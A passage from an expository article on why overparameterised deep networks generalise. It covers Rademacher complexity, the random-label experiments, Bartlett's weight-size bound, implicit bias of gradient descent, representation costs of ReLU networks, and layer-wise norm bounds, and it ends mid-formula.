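# Norm-based complexity measures and the implicit bias of gradient descent as explanations of generalisation in deep networks

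## Why counting parameters does not explain generalisation

Generalisation is a trained model's ability to predict correctly on data not used in its training. Deep neural networks often generalise well even when they have many times more adjustable parameters than training examples, a situation in which older statistical theory gives no guarantee that they will. One family of explanations looks at the size of the parameters instead of their number. It measures size with a norm, a mathematical notion of length, and holds that gradient descent, the standard training procedure, tends to arrive at parameters of small norm even without a penalty on large norms. Researchers call this tendency implicit bias. A complexity measure is a number computed from a trained network that should rise as the network generalises worse. In the textbook *Mathematics of Data Science*, Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer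 (2026) count the reasons why overparameterised models (those with more parameters than training examples) work so well among the field's unsolved problems.

### Errors and function classes

The training error of a classifier that sorts photographs into cats and dogs is the share of the training photographs it gets wrong. The classifier's test error is the probability that it gets a new photograph wrong, where new and old photographs come independently from the same source. In practice, people estimate the test error on photographs they kept out of training. The generalisation gap is the test error minus the training error. A classifier that mislabels 1% of the training photographs and 8% of new ones has a gap of 7 percentage points.

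A low training error does not by itself guarantee a low test error, because training chooses the classifier after looking at the data. If someone fixes a classifier first and then draws a few thousand examples, its error on those examples will almost certainly be close to its test error. This does not hold for a classifier chosen to fit the examples. A lookup table that stores every training photograph, for instance, has a training error of zero but is useless on any other photograph. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (Nagarajan, 2021) discusses this problem in detail, along with the classical solution, uniform convergence, which guarantees that training and test error are close for every function in a class at once, and hence for whichever one training selects. A function class is the set of all functions that a model can compute as its parameters vary, such as all the ways of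 dividing a plane in two with a straight line.

The richer the class, the weaker the guarantee, so the theory needs a measure of richness. The VC dimension (after Vapnik and Chervonenkis) is the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. Straight lines can split three suitably placed points in the plane in all eight ways, but no four points in all sixteen, so their VC dimension is 3. Rademacher complexity is a finer measure, because it depends on the actual sample $x_1,\dots,x_n$. It is the answer to the question of how well the class can match random plus and minus signs $\sigma_1,\dots,\sigma_n$, on average over the signs:

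$$\hat{\mathfrak R}_n(\mathcal F)=\mathbb E_\sigma\,\sup_{f\in\mathcal F}\left|\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sigma_i f(x_i)\right|.$$

For functions with values ±1, a class with a single member scores close to 0 on a large sample, and a class that can produce every labelling scores 1, the maximum. (Some authors drop the absolute value. This changes nothing for a class that contains $-f$ along with every $f$, as all the classes below do.)

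The link to generalisation is a theorem. If every function in the class has values between $-b$ and $b$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the draw of the sample, the sample average and the true average of every function in the class differ by at most

$$2\,\mathfrak R_n(\mathcal F)+b\sqrt{\frac{2\log(1/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $\mathfrak R_n$ is the expected value of $\hat{\mathfrak R}_n$ over samples. The functions here can be the errors of classifiers, in which case the difference is the generalisation gap. Sonoda, Mizuno and colleagues (2025), in *Lean Formalization of Generalization Error Bound by Rademacher Complexity*, wrote out the whole proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

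The VC dimension of neural networks grows with the number of weights, and the standard bound on the gap between training and test error is of the order of $\sqrt{p/n}$ for $p$ parameters and $n$ examples. With 1.65 million parameters and 50,000 examples, both ordinary figures for a small image classifier, this is about 5.7. The bound is vacuous because an error rate cannot exceed 1. The number of parameters is also a poor guide to the richness of a model class. For example, the curves $\sin(\alpha x)$ have one parameter but infinite VC dimension, a textbook case that Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) recall in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*.

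### Networks, norms and training

A feed-forward ReLU network with $L$ layers computes

$$f(x)=W_L\,\phi(W_{L-1}\,\phi(\cdots\phi(W_1x)\cdots)),\qquad \phi(t)=\max(0,t).$$

Each layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix, and every layer except the last then sets the negative entries of the result to zero, an operation called the rectified linear unit (ReLU). Practical networks usually also add a constant vector, called a bias term, at each layer, but much of the theory omits it.

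The $\ell_1$ norm of a vector is the sum of the absolute values of its entries, and the $\ell_2$ norm is its ordinary length, so $(3,-4)$ has $\ell_1$ norm 7 and $\ell_2$ norm 5. For a matrix, the Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, and the spectral norm is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. The diagonal matrix with diagonal entries 3 and 4 has Frobenius norm 5 and spectral norm 4.

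A classifier usually outputs one score per class and predicts the class with the highest score. Its margin on an example is the score of the correct class minus the highest score among the others. If a cat photograph gets 2.0 for "cat" and 1.5 for "dog", the margin is 0.5. A negative margin means the classifier got the example wrong. With two classes and a single score $f(x)$, the margin is usually defined as $y f(x)$, where the label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$.

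Training error changes in jumps, so training minimises a smooth substitute, the loss $\mathcal L(\theta)$. A common choice for two classes is the average of $\log(1+e^{-yf(x)})$ over the training set. Gradient descent starts from some initial weights $\theta_0$, usually random, and repeatedly takes a small step downhill, $\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\eta\nabla\mathcal L(\theta_t)$, where $\eta$ is the step size. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates the gradient from a few examples at a time. Gradient flow, $d\theta/dt=-\nabla\mathcal L(\theta)$, is the limit as the step size goes to zero. Theorists often prove their results for gradient flow because it is easier to analyse (Vardi, 2022, *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms*).

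### The random-label experiment

The usual bounds may come out larger than 1 only because they are crude, but *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) showed a deeper problem. Zhang and colleagues trained several standard networks on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 training images in ten classes. They trained each network once with the true labels and once with every label replaced by a class drawn at random, keeping the architecture, the optimiser and its settings the same. The figures below are for training without data augmentation (randomly altered copies of the images) and without weight decay (a penalty on the $\ell_2$ norm of the weights).

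| Network | Parameters | True labels: training / test accuracy | Random labels: training / test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception (convolutional) | 1,649,402 | 100% / 85.75% | 100% / 9.78% |
| Small AlexNet (convolutional) | 1,387,786 | 100% / 76.07% | 99.82% / 9.86% |
| Fully connected, 3 hidden layers of 512 | 1,735,178 | 100% / 52.39% | 100% / 10.48% |
| Fully connected, 1 hidden layer of 512 | 1,209,866 | 100% / 50.51% | 99.34% / 10.61% |

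Random labels have no relation to the images, so test accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 10%, the level of chance. The networks still fit the training labels almost perfectly, and training took only a small constant factor longer. They could also fit images of pure noise. When Zhang and colleagues randomised only a fraction of the labels, training error stayed at zero while test error rose steadily with that fraction. On ImageNet, with about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network reached 95.20% training accuracy on random labels and 0.11% test accuracy.

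The small Inception network has a generalisation gap of about 0.14 with true labels and about 0.90 with random ones, although the function class, the number of parameters and the number of examples are the same. A bound that depends only on these and holds for any data must be at least 0.90 to be correct for random labels, so it is also at least 0.90 for the true labels. In terms of the earlier definitions, a class that can fit random labels has a Rademacher complexity near its maximum.

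Sterkenburg and colleagues explain that the "effective" class, meaning the functions SGD can reach rather than all those the architecture can express, is also rich, because SGD with the same settings reached functions that fit random labels. Appealing to a smaller effective class therefore does not, as it stands, explain generalisation. They also point out that this does not contradict the classical theorems, which guarantee generalisation for simple classes whatever the source of the data. A rich class may still generalise well on particular kinds of data without such a guarantee.

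A small network can memorise a training set. Zhang and colleagues proved that a two-layer ReLU network with $2n+d$ weights can fit any real-valued labels on any $n$ distinct points in $d$ dimensions. The construction projects the points onto a line and gives each point its own hidden unit, with thresholds set so that the first unit is active on every point, the second on all but the first point, and so on. The output weights then solve a triangular system of equations, which always has a solution. For the CIFAR-10 images, which the experiment cropped to 2,352 numbers each, this construction uses 102,352 weights, less than a tenth as many as the smallest network in the table.

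Explicit regularisation does not explain generalisation either. The small Inception network reached 89.05% on the CIFAR-10 test set with data augmentation and weight decay, and 85.75% with neither, so it generalised even without them. On ImageNet with random labels, training accuracy still reached 91.18% with both dropout (randomly switching off units during training) and weight decay, so these techniques did not prevent the network from memorising most of the labels.

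### A bound with no dimension in it

The experiment leaves open an explanation based on the particular function that training finds. Training on true labels produces different weights from training on random labels, and some property of the weights may distinguish the two cases. This idea is modelled on the linear predictor $x\mapsto w\cdot x$, where a bound on the norm of $w$ replaces the bound on the number of parameters.

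Suppose the weights satisfy $\|w\|_2\le B$ and every input satisfies $\|x_i\|_2\le R$. Then the Rademacher complexity of the class is at most $BR/\sqrt n$. The proof takes one line of algebra:

$$\mathbb E_\sigma\sup_{\|w\|_2\le B}\left|\frac1n\,w\cdot\sum_i\sigma_ix_i\right|\;\le\;\frac Bn\,\mathbb E_\sigma\left\|\sum_i\sigma_ix_i\right\|_2\;\le\;\frac Bn\sqrt{\mathbb E_\sigma\left\|\sum_i\sigma_ix_i\right\|_2^2}\;=\;\frac Bn\sqrt{\sum_i\|x_i\|_2^2}\;\le\;\frac{BR}{\sqrt n}.$$

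The first step uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, $|w\cdot u| \le \|w\|_2\|u\|_2$. The second holds because the average of a quantity never exceeds the square root of the average of its square. The equality follows from expanding the square. Each cross term $\sigma_i\sigma_j\,x_i\cdot x_j$ with $i\ne j$ averages to zero because the two signs are independent, leaving only the squared lengths.

The number of coordinates, which for a linear predictor is the number of parameters, does not appear in this result. Turning the result into a bound on test error requires the margin. For two classes and any fixed threshold $\gamma>0$, the standard margin bound, which Nagarajan also sets out, bounds the test error by the share of training examples with margin below $\gamma$, plus $2BR/(\gamma\sqrt n)$, plus a sampling term that shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$. With 50,000 examples, $R=1$ and $B/\gamma=10$,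 the middle term is about 0.09, whether the inputs have a hundred coordinates or a hundred million. The ratio $B/\gamma$ matters because doubling $w$ doubles every margin without changing any prediction, so a norm means little unless it is compared with the margin.

The theorem fixes $B$ in advance, but a trained predictor's norm is known only after training. To handle this, we can apply the theorem to a list of values, such as $B=1,2,4,\ldots$, assign each a share of the failure probability $\delta$, and use the smallest value that is at least the predictor's norm. This loosens the bound only slightly.

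The bound also depends on the choice of norm. If $\|w\|_1\le W$ and no input coordinate exceeds $X$ in absolute value, the version that Sonoda and colleagues verified is $XW\sqrt{2\log(2d)}/\sqrt n$. This bound does depend on the dimension $d$, but only through a logarithm. With a million coordinates, the factor $\sqrt{2\log(2d)}$ is about 5.4. *On the Rademacher Complexity of Linear Hypothesis Sets* (Awasthi, Frank and Mohri, 2020) treats the general family of $\ell_p$ norms in the same way.

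### The two-part argument

Researchers hope to repeat this pattern in deep networks. The argument is that networks whose weights have a small norm relative to their margins have a small generalisation gap, however many parameters they have, and that gradient-based training finds such networks on real data without a penalty term. Nagarajan describes the research programme similarly, as a search for a property that SGD produces and that provably implies good generalisation.

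Linear regression with more coordinates than examples shows how the claim about training can be true. Infinitely many weight vectors fit the training labels exactly. Zhang and colleagues observed that every SGD update adds a multiple of a training input to $w$, so if $w$ starts at zero, it remains a linear combination of the training inputs. As long as no training input is a linear combination of the others, exactly one such $w$ fits all the labels. Any other exact solution differs from it by a vector perpendicular to every training input, so it is longer. SGD therefore finds the solution of smallest $\ell_2$ norm, even though the loss does not penalise the norm.

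The claim that small-norm predictors generalise and the claim that gradient descent finds them are independent. If gradient descent starts far from zero on the same regression, it converges to the exact solution nearest its starting point, as Vardi explains. It never changes the component of the starting vector perpendicular to the data, so the final norm can be arbitrarily large. The bound for small norms still holds, but it gives no useful guarantee for this predictor.

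In an experiment by Zhang and colleagues, the solution with the larger norm had the lower test error. They used a kernel method, which is a linear predictor on transformed inputs, to compute the minimum-norm exact fit to MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits. The solution had a norm of about 220 and a test error of 1.2%. When they preprocessed the images with a wavelet transform, the minimum norm rose to 390 and the test error fell to 0.6%. The comparison is not quite a fair test of the theory, because preprocessing also changes the length $R$ of the inputs, which is multiplied by the norm in the bound. Zhang and colleagues nonetheless concluded that minimum norm was "only a very small piece of the generalization story".

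For deep networks both claims are harder to establish. Sterkenburg and colleagues object that many recent accounts call a low-norm solution simple and assume that it will therefore generalise well, without a theorem connecting the two. Such a theorem exists for the class of linear predictors with norm at most $B$, but deep networks need their own version for a class of networks. In 1996 Peter Bartlett proved one for an older type of network. Vardi adds that even where margin bounds exist for modern networks, it is unclear whether they are tight enough to explain how many training examples networks need in practice.

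## Weight size instead of network size, 1996 to 2014

The norm bound for linear predictors has a counterpart for multilayer networks that predates deep learning. In the 1990s, people were already training networks with far more weights than training examples, often with good results that VC bounds could not explain. Peter Bartlett, in *For valid generalization, the size of the weights is more important* (1996), argued that the size of the weights is what matters and proved a bound that does not depend on their number.

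### Bartlett's bound

Bartlett studied networks of sigmoid units. A sigmoid unit takes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes it through a fixed, bounded function with limited slope, such as the S-shaped curve $1/(1+e^{-t})$. He required the absolute values of the weights into each unit to add up to at most $A$, but allowed any number of units in a layer.

With enough units, such networks can produce every labelling of arbitrarily many points, so their VC dimension can be infinite. But many of those labellings rely on tiny differences in the output, so Bartlett used the fat-shattering dimension, which ignores such differences. At scale $\gamma$, it is the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way with each output at least $\gamma$ above or below a threshold for that point. For networks with bounded weights, it is finite for every $\gamma>0$.

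The theorem has the same form as the linear margin bound. Take a network with $L$ layers, $n$ training examples, and inputs with $d$ coordinates, none larger than $B$ in absolute value. With high probability the test error is at most the share of training examples with margin below $\gamma$, plus a term that grows, up to constants and further logarithms, like

$$\frac{B\,(cA)^{L(L+1)/2}}{\gamma^{L}}\sqrt{\frac{\log d}{n}},$$

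where $c$ is a constant. Training on squared error with labels $\pm1$ helps to keep the share of small margins low. An example with margin below $\gamma<1$ has a squared error above $(1-\gamma)^2$, so if the average squared error is 0.01, at most 4% of the examples can have a margin below 0.5.

The bound does not depend on the number of units because of a lemma that Bartlett credits to Maurey. A weighted sum of unit outputs whose weights have absolute values adding up to at most $A$ is $A$ times a weighted average of those outputs, their negatives and zero. The lemma guarantees that a weighted average of any number of functions of size at most $b$ lies within about $b/\sqrt k$ of an average of only $k$ of them. A few units can therefore approximate a layer of any width, and the number needed depends on $A$ and the required accuracy. The proof repeats this step for every layer, and the errors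 compound.

The bound therefore worsens quickly with depth. Suppose $cA=2$, $B=\gamma=1$ and $d=1{,}000$, and ignore the remaining constants and logarithms. To reduce the second term to 0.1, a two-layer network needs about 44,000 examples, a three-layer network 2.8 million and a five-layer network about 740 billion. These figures only illustrate the rate of growth, but a bound of this form is of little use for deep networks unless $cA$ is close to or below 1.

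Bartlett claimed that if training finds a network with small weights and small squared error, the network will generalise. He took this as support for weight decay and for early stopping (ending training before the error on the training set reaches its minimum), two common ways of keeping weights small. He did not argue that training would find small weights on its own. *The Sample Complexity of Pattern-Classification with Neural Networks* (Bartlett, 1998) is the journal version of the work.

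### Larger networks with lower test error

The idea that training might keep the weights small by itself came from an experiment on network size. Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro (2014), in *In Search of the Real Inductive Bias*, trained ReLU networks with one hidden layer on MNIST and CIFAR-10, shrinking every image to 100 pixels. They used 50,000 training images from MNIST and 40,000 from CIFAR-10, and they varied the number of hidden units. They ran SGD until the training loss reached zero, with no weight decay, no dropout and no other explicit regularisation. (The usual loss never reaches exactly zero, so they modified it slightly to be zero on examples with a very large margin.)

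On MNIST, 32 hidden units were enough for zero training error. With 100 inputs and 10 outputs, that is 3,520 weights. Test error kept falling as the network grew beyond this size, and it did not rise even when the weights outnumbered the training examples, which happens at about 455 units. If the number of weights determined how well a network generalises, test error should have risen, because the fit to the training data could not improve any further.

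Neyshabur and colleagues then tested several other explanations, using only 2,000 training images and averaging over five runs. One was that larger networks might be better able to express the true rule. They trained a small network, with 4 hidden units for MNIST and 16 for CIFAR-10, and relabelled the training, validation and test data with its predictions. A network of that size could now express the rule exactly, so extra units could not help express it better, yet the test error still fell as the network grew. They also replaced 5% of these labels with random ones, to give the larger networks some noise to overfit, and again saw no significant overfitting. Weight decay improved the results slightly, but larger networks still did better. The effect did not depend on the randomness of SGD either, since batch conjugate gradient, which uses the whole training set at every step, behaved almost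 identically.

Their explanation was that the optimiser leads to solutions of low complexity, "for some notion of complexity, perhaps norm". Many weight settings give a wide network zero training error, and they expected most of these settings to generalise very badly, so something must favour the ones that generalise well. Extra units could help by allowing a fit of lower complexity than any smaller network can achieve.

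The experiment is good evidence that the number of weights does not control generalisation here, but much weaker evidence that a norm does. *Towards Understanding the Role of Over-Parametrization in Generalization of Neural Networks* (2018) reports the same effect of width in two-layer ReLU networks and in ResNet18, a deeper image classifier, and concludes that the norm and margin measures then available did not explain it. *Scaling description of generalization with number of parameters in deep learning* (2019) offers a rival explanation, in which random initial weights make a trained network's output vary from run to run. This variation shrinks as the number of parameters grows, and test error falls towards a plateau, except for a spike near the size at which the network can only just fit the data. On this account, averaging several medium-sized networks should give a lower error than one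 large network for the same amount of computation. Test error would be expected to fall under either explanation, so the width experiment alone cannot distinguish them.

### Why penalising squared weights favours few units

Neyshabur and colleagues also worked out what a small norm would mean if training did favour it. They considered a two-layer ReLU network with one output, $f(x)=\sum_h v_h\,\phi(u_h\cdot x)$, where $u_h$ is the vector of weights into hidden unit $h$ and $v_h$ is the weight from it to the output. Weight decay adds to the training loss the penalty

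$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_h\left(\|u_h\|_2^2+v_h^2\right).$$

They prove that minimising the loss with this penalty is equivalent to minimising it with the penalty $\lambda\sum_h|v_h|$ while constraining every $u_h$ to length 1. An $\ell_2$ penalty on all the weights therefore acts as an $\ell_1$ penalty on the output weights.

The proof uses the fact that a ReLU unit can trade weight between its input and its output. For any $c>0$, multiplying $u_h$ by $c$ and dividing $v_h$ by $c$ leaves the function unchanged, because $\phi(ct)=c\,\phi(t)$. The penalty does change, and the inequality between the arithmetic and geometric means gives its lowest possible value:

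$$\tfrac12\left(\|u_h\|_2^2+v_h^2\right)\;\ge\;\|u_h\|_2\,|v_h|.$$

Rescaling does not affect the right-hand side. The two sides are equal when $\|u_h\|_2=|v_h|$, which we can achieve by choosing $c=\sqrt{|v_h|/\|u_h\|_2}$. At the optimum, then, each unit contributes exactly $\|u_h\|_2|v_h|$. Because rescaling preserves this product, we can rescale once more so that $\|u_h\|_2=1$ and write the contribution as $|v_h|$. For example, with $\lambda=1$, a unit with $\|u_h\|_2=4$ and $v_h=1$ has a penalty of 8.5. Halving the input weights and doubling the output weight gives the same function with a penalty of 4, the product of the original 4 and 1.

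An $\ell_1$ penalty, unlike an $\ell_2$ penalty, tends to make many coefficients exactly zero. Weight decay on a two-layer ReLU network therefore favours functions that a small number of units can compute, even though it does not penalise the number of units directly.

In the $\ell_1$ form, training amounts to choosing units from the infinite collection of all units with unit-length input weights. Neyshabur and colleagues point out that some optimal choice uses at most $n+1$ of them for $n$ training examples, so a network with more than $n$ hidden units can reach the same minimum as an infinitely wide one. Below that width, adding units can lower the smallest penalty at which the network fits the data but never raise it, since a wider network can set its spare weights to zero. This matches their guess about the width experiment, but the theorem describes training with a penalty, and the networks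 in the main experiment were trained without one.

### The matrix version

Without the ReLU, a two-layer network with several outputs computes $Wx$ with $W=VU^\top$, where the columns of $U$ and $V$ hold the weights into and out of each hidden unit. Limiting the number of hidden units limits the rank of $W$. Limiting the squared weights has a different effect, which researchers on matrix factorisation knew before 2014:

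$$\min_{W=VU^\top}\;\tfrac12\left(\|U\|_F^2+\|V\|_F^2\right)=\|W\|_*,$$

where $\|W\|_*$ is the nuclear norm, also called the trace norm. This is the sum of the singular values of $W$, the factors by which the matrix stretches space along a set of perpendicular directions. The largest singular value is the spectral norm, and the number of non-zero ones is the rank.

The reasoning is the same as before. Hidden unit $h$ contributes the rank-one matrix $v_hu_h^\top$. After the best rescaling, half the sum of the unit's squared weights is $\|v_h\|_2\|u_h\|_2$, which is the nuclear norm of $v_hu_h^\top$. By the triangle inequality, the total over all hidden units is at least $\|W\|_*$. The singular value decomposition, which writes $W$ as a sum of one rank-one matrix per non-zero singular value, achieves this minimum. For the diagonal matrix with entries 3 and 4, the factorisation with $V=W$ and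 $U$ the identity gives $\frac12(25+2)=13.5$. If both factors are the diagonal matrix with entries $\sqrt3$ and 2, the total is 7, the nuclear norm.

Neyshabur and colleagues saw matrix factorisation as a model for deep learning. Minimising error under a limit on rank is computationally hard, while the nuclear norm is convex, has generalisation guarantees, and had often worked better in practice than a limit on rank. They suggested that a finite network is best thought of as an approximation to an infinite one with a bounded norm. Researchers disagree on the separate question of whether gradient descent without a penalty minimises the nuclear norm.

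### From weights to functions

Many different weight settings compute the same function, and predictions depend only on the function. The natural quantity to study is therefore the representation cost of a function, the smallest weight norm with which a given architecture can compute it. For two-layer ReLU networks of any width, it is the smallest value of $\frac12\sum_h(\|u_h\|_2^2+v_h^2)$, or equivalently of $\sum_h|v_h|$ with unit-length $u_h$. Bias terms are free. A smooth curve is out of reach for any finite ReLU network, so its cost is the limit for networks that approximate it ever more closely. Writing $C(\theta)$ for the squared norm of the weights and $R(f)$ for the representation cost,

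$$\min_\theta\;\mathcal L(f_\theta)+\lambda\,C(\theta)\;=\;\min_f\;\mathcal L(f)+\lambda R(f),$$

an identity that *Bottleneck Structure in Learned Features* (2023) uses for networks of any depth. Training with weight decay is thus a search over functions with $R(f)$ as the penalty.

Savarese, Evron and colleagues (2019), in *How do infinite width bounded norm networks look in function space?*, found the cost exactly for functions of one variable:

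$$R(f)=\max\left(\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}|f''(x)|\,dx,\;\;|f'(-\infty)+f'(+\infty)|\right).$$

Here $f'(\pm\infty)$ are the slopes of $f$ far to the left and right, and at a kink the integral counts the size of the jump in slope. With one input and unit-length input weights, every unit has the form $\phi(x-b)$, which is flat to the left of $b$ and rises to the right, or $\phi(b-x)$, which rises to the left of $b$ and is flat to the right. Let $a_b$ and $a'_b$ be their output weights. The slope changes by $a_b+a'_b$ at $b$, so $\sum_b(|a_b|+|a'_b|)$ cannot be less than $\int|f''|$. The slope is $\sum_b a_b$ far to the right and $-\sum_b a'_b$ far to the left, so this sum cannot be less than $|f'(-\infty)+f'(+\infty)|$ either. Savarese and colleagues showed that a suitable division between the two kinds of unit always attains the larger of these two lower bounds.

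Take the tent function, which rises from 0 at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=1$, returns to 0 at $x=2$, and is zero elsewhere. Its slopes are 0, 1, −1 and 0, so the changes of slope are $+1$, $-2$ and $+1$, and the integral is 4. The outer slopes add up to 0, so the cost is 4. The network $\phi(x)-2\phi(x-1)+\phi(x-2)$ achieves this cost, since the absolute values of its output weights add up to 4. A tent of the same height and half the width has slopes twice as steep and a cost of 8. A tent with slopes of $\pm1$ and a height of 100 has a cost of 4. The formula needs its other term for functions such as the straight line $f(x)=x$, which has no kinks but takes two ReLU units to compute, as $\phi(x)-\phi(-x)$, and has a cost of $|1+1|=2$.

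If a network must fit a set of points exactly, one minimum-cost function joins them with straight lines and has suitable slopes beyond the outermost points. There are usually others, because a curve that bends gradually can have the same total change of slope as one with a sharp corner. Savarese and colleagues fitted 10 points with networks of 20 and 100 hidden units, using a small amount of weight decay. Both networks reached the minimum cost of 4.35 but computed visibly different functions. *ReLU Neural Networks with Linear Layers* (2023) notes that the minimiser becomes unique if the penalty also covers the biases. A small norm therefore narrows down the solutions but does not always determine a single one.

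### More than one input

In several dimensions a ReLU unit folds the function along a hyperplane (a line, if there are two inputs). To find the cost of a function, one needs to know how much folding each hyperplane contributes. Ongie, Soudry and colleagues (2019), in *A Function Space View of Bounded Norm Infinite Width ReLU Nets*, recovered this with the Radon transform, the operation behind computed tomography. It replaces a function by its integrals over all hyperplanes, $\mathcal Rf(w,b)=\int_{w\cdot x=b}f$, where $w$ is the direction perpendicular to the hyperplane and $b$ its distance from the origin. For an odd number of inputs $d$, and a function that is smooth enough and integrable, the cost is

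$$\|f\|_{\mathcal R}=\frac{1}{2(2\pi)^{d-1}}\int\left|\partial_b^{\,d+1}\,\mathcal Rf(w,b)\right|dw\,db.$$

When $d=1$, this reduces to $\int|f''|$. The formula assumes the network has an extra linear unit whose weights are not counted in the norm. Without this unit, the minimum norm also depends on the average slope of $f$ far from the origin, as it does in one dimension. Ongie and colleagues extended the definition to functions with kinks and to even $d$.

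Squeezing a function to a fraction $\varepsilon$ of its width multiplies this cost by $1/\varepsilon$. Fitting the training points with ever narrower spikes therefore increases the cost, as it should for a measure of complexity. However, finite cost requires more smoothness in higher dimensions. Every function whose derivatives up to order $d+1$ are integrable has finite cost, but rougher functions may not. For odd $d\ge3$, the bump $(1-\|x\|_2^2)^k$, cut off at the unit ball, has finite cost only if $k\ge(d+1)/2$.

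Some very simple functions require an infinite norm in a two-layer network. One is the pyramid $\max(0,\,1-|x_1|-|x_2|)$, the two-dimensional version of the tent. Two-layer networks can approximate it arbitrarily well only if their norm grows without bound, whatever their width, yet a small three-layer network computes it exactly. The gap in norm between the two depths is therefore infinite, whereas comparisons by size usually find that a shallow network needs many more units than a deep one.

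Ongie and colleagues also proved that this measure of weight size is not the norm of any kernel method, so a kernel machine cannot reproduce the effect of weight decay on these networks. Kernel norms satisfy the parallelogram law $\|f+g\|^2+\|f-g\|^2=2\|f\|^2+2\|g\|^2$. Let $f$ and $g$ be single ReLU units with different directions and output weight 1. The measure is 1 for each unit and 2 for both their sum and their difference, so the left side is 8 and the right side is 4.

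### What depth changes

For deep linear networks, which multiply the input by $L$ matrices with no ReLU in between, there is an exact formula. Ledent, Alves and Lei (2025), in *Generalization Bounds for Rank-sparse Neural Networks*, state it as follows. If the hidden layers are at least as wide as the smaller dimension of $W$, then

$$\min_{W_L\cdots W_1=W}\;\sum_{\ell=1}^L\|W_\ell\|_F^2\;=\;L\sum_i\sigma_i^{2/L},$$

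where $\sigma_i$ are the singular values of $W$. The sum on the right is a power of what is known as the Schatten quasi-norm with exponent $2/L$. For a single positive number $\sigma$, the formula is the inequality of arithmetic and geometric means again: among all ways of writing $\sigma$ as a product of $L$ factors, the sum of squares is smallest when every factor is $\sigma^{1/L}$. With $L=2$, the formula gives twice the nuclear norm.

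As $L$ grows, $\sigma_i^{2/L}$ approaches 1 for every non-zero singular value $\sigma_i$, so $\sum_i\sigma_i^{2/L}$ approaches the rank of the matrix. The table compares this sum for a rank-2 matrix and a rank-1 matrix.

| Singular values | $L=2$ | $L=3$ | $L=4$ | $L=10$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 and 0 | 3 | 2.08 | 1.73 | 1.25 |

With two or three layers, the rank-2 matrix has the smaller weight-decay penalty. From four layers on, the rank-1 matrix has the smaller penalty, although its entries are larger. Weight decay on a deep linear network therefore favours low rank even when this requires larger weights.

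With more than two layers, the cost also stops behaving like a norm. Under a norm, the average of two objects of size 1 has size at most 1. The diagonal matrices with entries $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ each have $\sum_i\sigma_i^{2/L}=1$. Their average has entries $(\frac12,\frac12)$, for which the sum is 1 when $L=2$ but about 1.41 when $L=4$. In *Representation Costs in Data Science*, Ongie and Parhi (2026) proved that the same is true of deep ReLU networks with more than two layers and at least two inputs and two outputs. They also proved that for $N$ training examples, hidden layers of $N^2$ units are wide enough to reach the minimum over networks of every width.

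It is only partly known how far the preference for low rank carries over to ReLU networks. For a network with a single ReLU layer and several linear ones, *The Role of Linear Layers in Nonlinear Interpolating Networks* (2022) derives a cost that contains a Schatten quasi-norm of the weights into the ReLU units, which favours functions that depend on only a few directions of the input. There is no comparable formula for networks with a ReLU after every hidden layer. Ongie and Parhi describe a result by Arthur Jacot that, in the limit of infinite depth, the cost of a piecewise linear function lies between two generalisations of rank. The upper one, the bottleneck rank, is the smallest number of intermediate variables through which the function can be computed exactly. Jacot's conjecture that the cost converges to the bottleneck rank remains open.

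The effect of depth also depends on how one measures the weights. In *Deep Neural Variation Spaces*, Nakhleh and Nowak (2026) used a constraint close to Bartlett's, in which the absolute values of the weights into each hidden unit beyond the first layer add up to at most 1. For ReLU networks with one input, they proved that extra layers enlarge the class of functions by at most a fixed factor, however many layers there are. Deep networks can produce rapidly oscillating functions with few units, but under this constraint they need a large norm to do so, because the oscillations rely on weights whose effects multiply from layer to layer.

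## Bounds built from the norms of each layer, 2015 onward

Bartlett's 1996 theorem covers networks of bounded sigmoid units and one particular norm of their weights. ReLU units have no upper limit on their output, and weight decay penalises a different norm. In *Norm-Based Capacity Control in Neural Networks*, Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro (2015) worked out which norms bound the Rademacher complexity of a ReLU network of any width, and how the bound depends on depth. Most later bounds have the same form, a product of one norm per layer divided by the square root of the number of training examples. For classification, the margin is also in the denominator, as it is for linear predictors.

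### Group norms

The group norm of a weight matrix $W$ with one row per unit takes the $\ell_p$ norm of the weights coming into each unit, and then the $\ell_q$ norm of the resulting list of numbers:

$$\|W\|_{p,q}=\Big(\sum_i\Big(\sum_j|W_{ij}|^p\Big)^{q/p}\Big)^{1/q}.$$

When $q=\infty$, the group norm is the largest of the units' $\ell_p$ norms. Suppose a layer has two units, with incoming weights $(3,-4)$ and $(0,5)$. For $p=q=2$, the group norm is the Frobenius norm, $\sqrt{50}\approx7.07$. For $p=1$ and $q=\infty$, it is 7, the larger of the two $\ell_1$ norms and the quantity Bartlett limited. For $p=2$ and $q=\infty$, it is 5.

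To combine $L$ layers, one can multiply their group norms or add up their $q$-th powers:

$$P=\prod_{\ell=1}^L\|W_\ell\|_{p,q},\qquad T=\Big(\sum_{\ell=1}^L\|W_\ell\|_{p,q}^q\Big)^{1/q}.$$

For $p=q=2$, $T^2$ is the sum of all squared weights, which weight decay penalises. Neyshabur and colleagues proved that the two measures are equivalent for ReLU networks. If $P$ is the smallest product with which a network can compute a given function, the smallest total is $L^{1/q}P^{1/L}$. The proof applies the rescaling argument for a single hidden unit to whole layers, and the total is smallest when all layers have the same norm. For example, if two layers have Frobenius norms 8 and 2, their squared weights add up to 68. Rescaling both norms to 4 reduces this sum to 32 and keeps the product at 16.

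The equivalence applies to the smallest-norm weights that represent a given function. A trained network with unbalanced layers can have a small product but a large sum.

The main theorem bounds the complexity of all networks with $L$ layers, $H$ units in each hidden layer and a product of at most $P$:

$$\hat{\mathfrak R}_n\;\le\;P\,\Big(2\,H^{\,[1-1/p-1/q]_+}\Big)^{L-1}\,\hat{\mathfrak R}_n^{\,\mathrm{lin}}.$$

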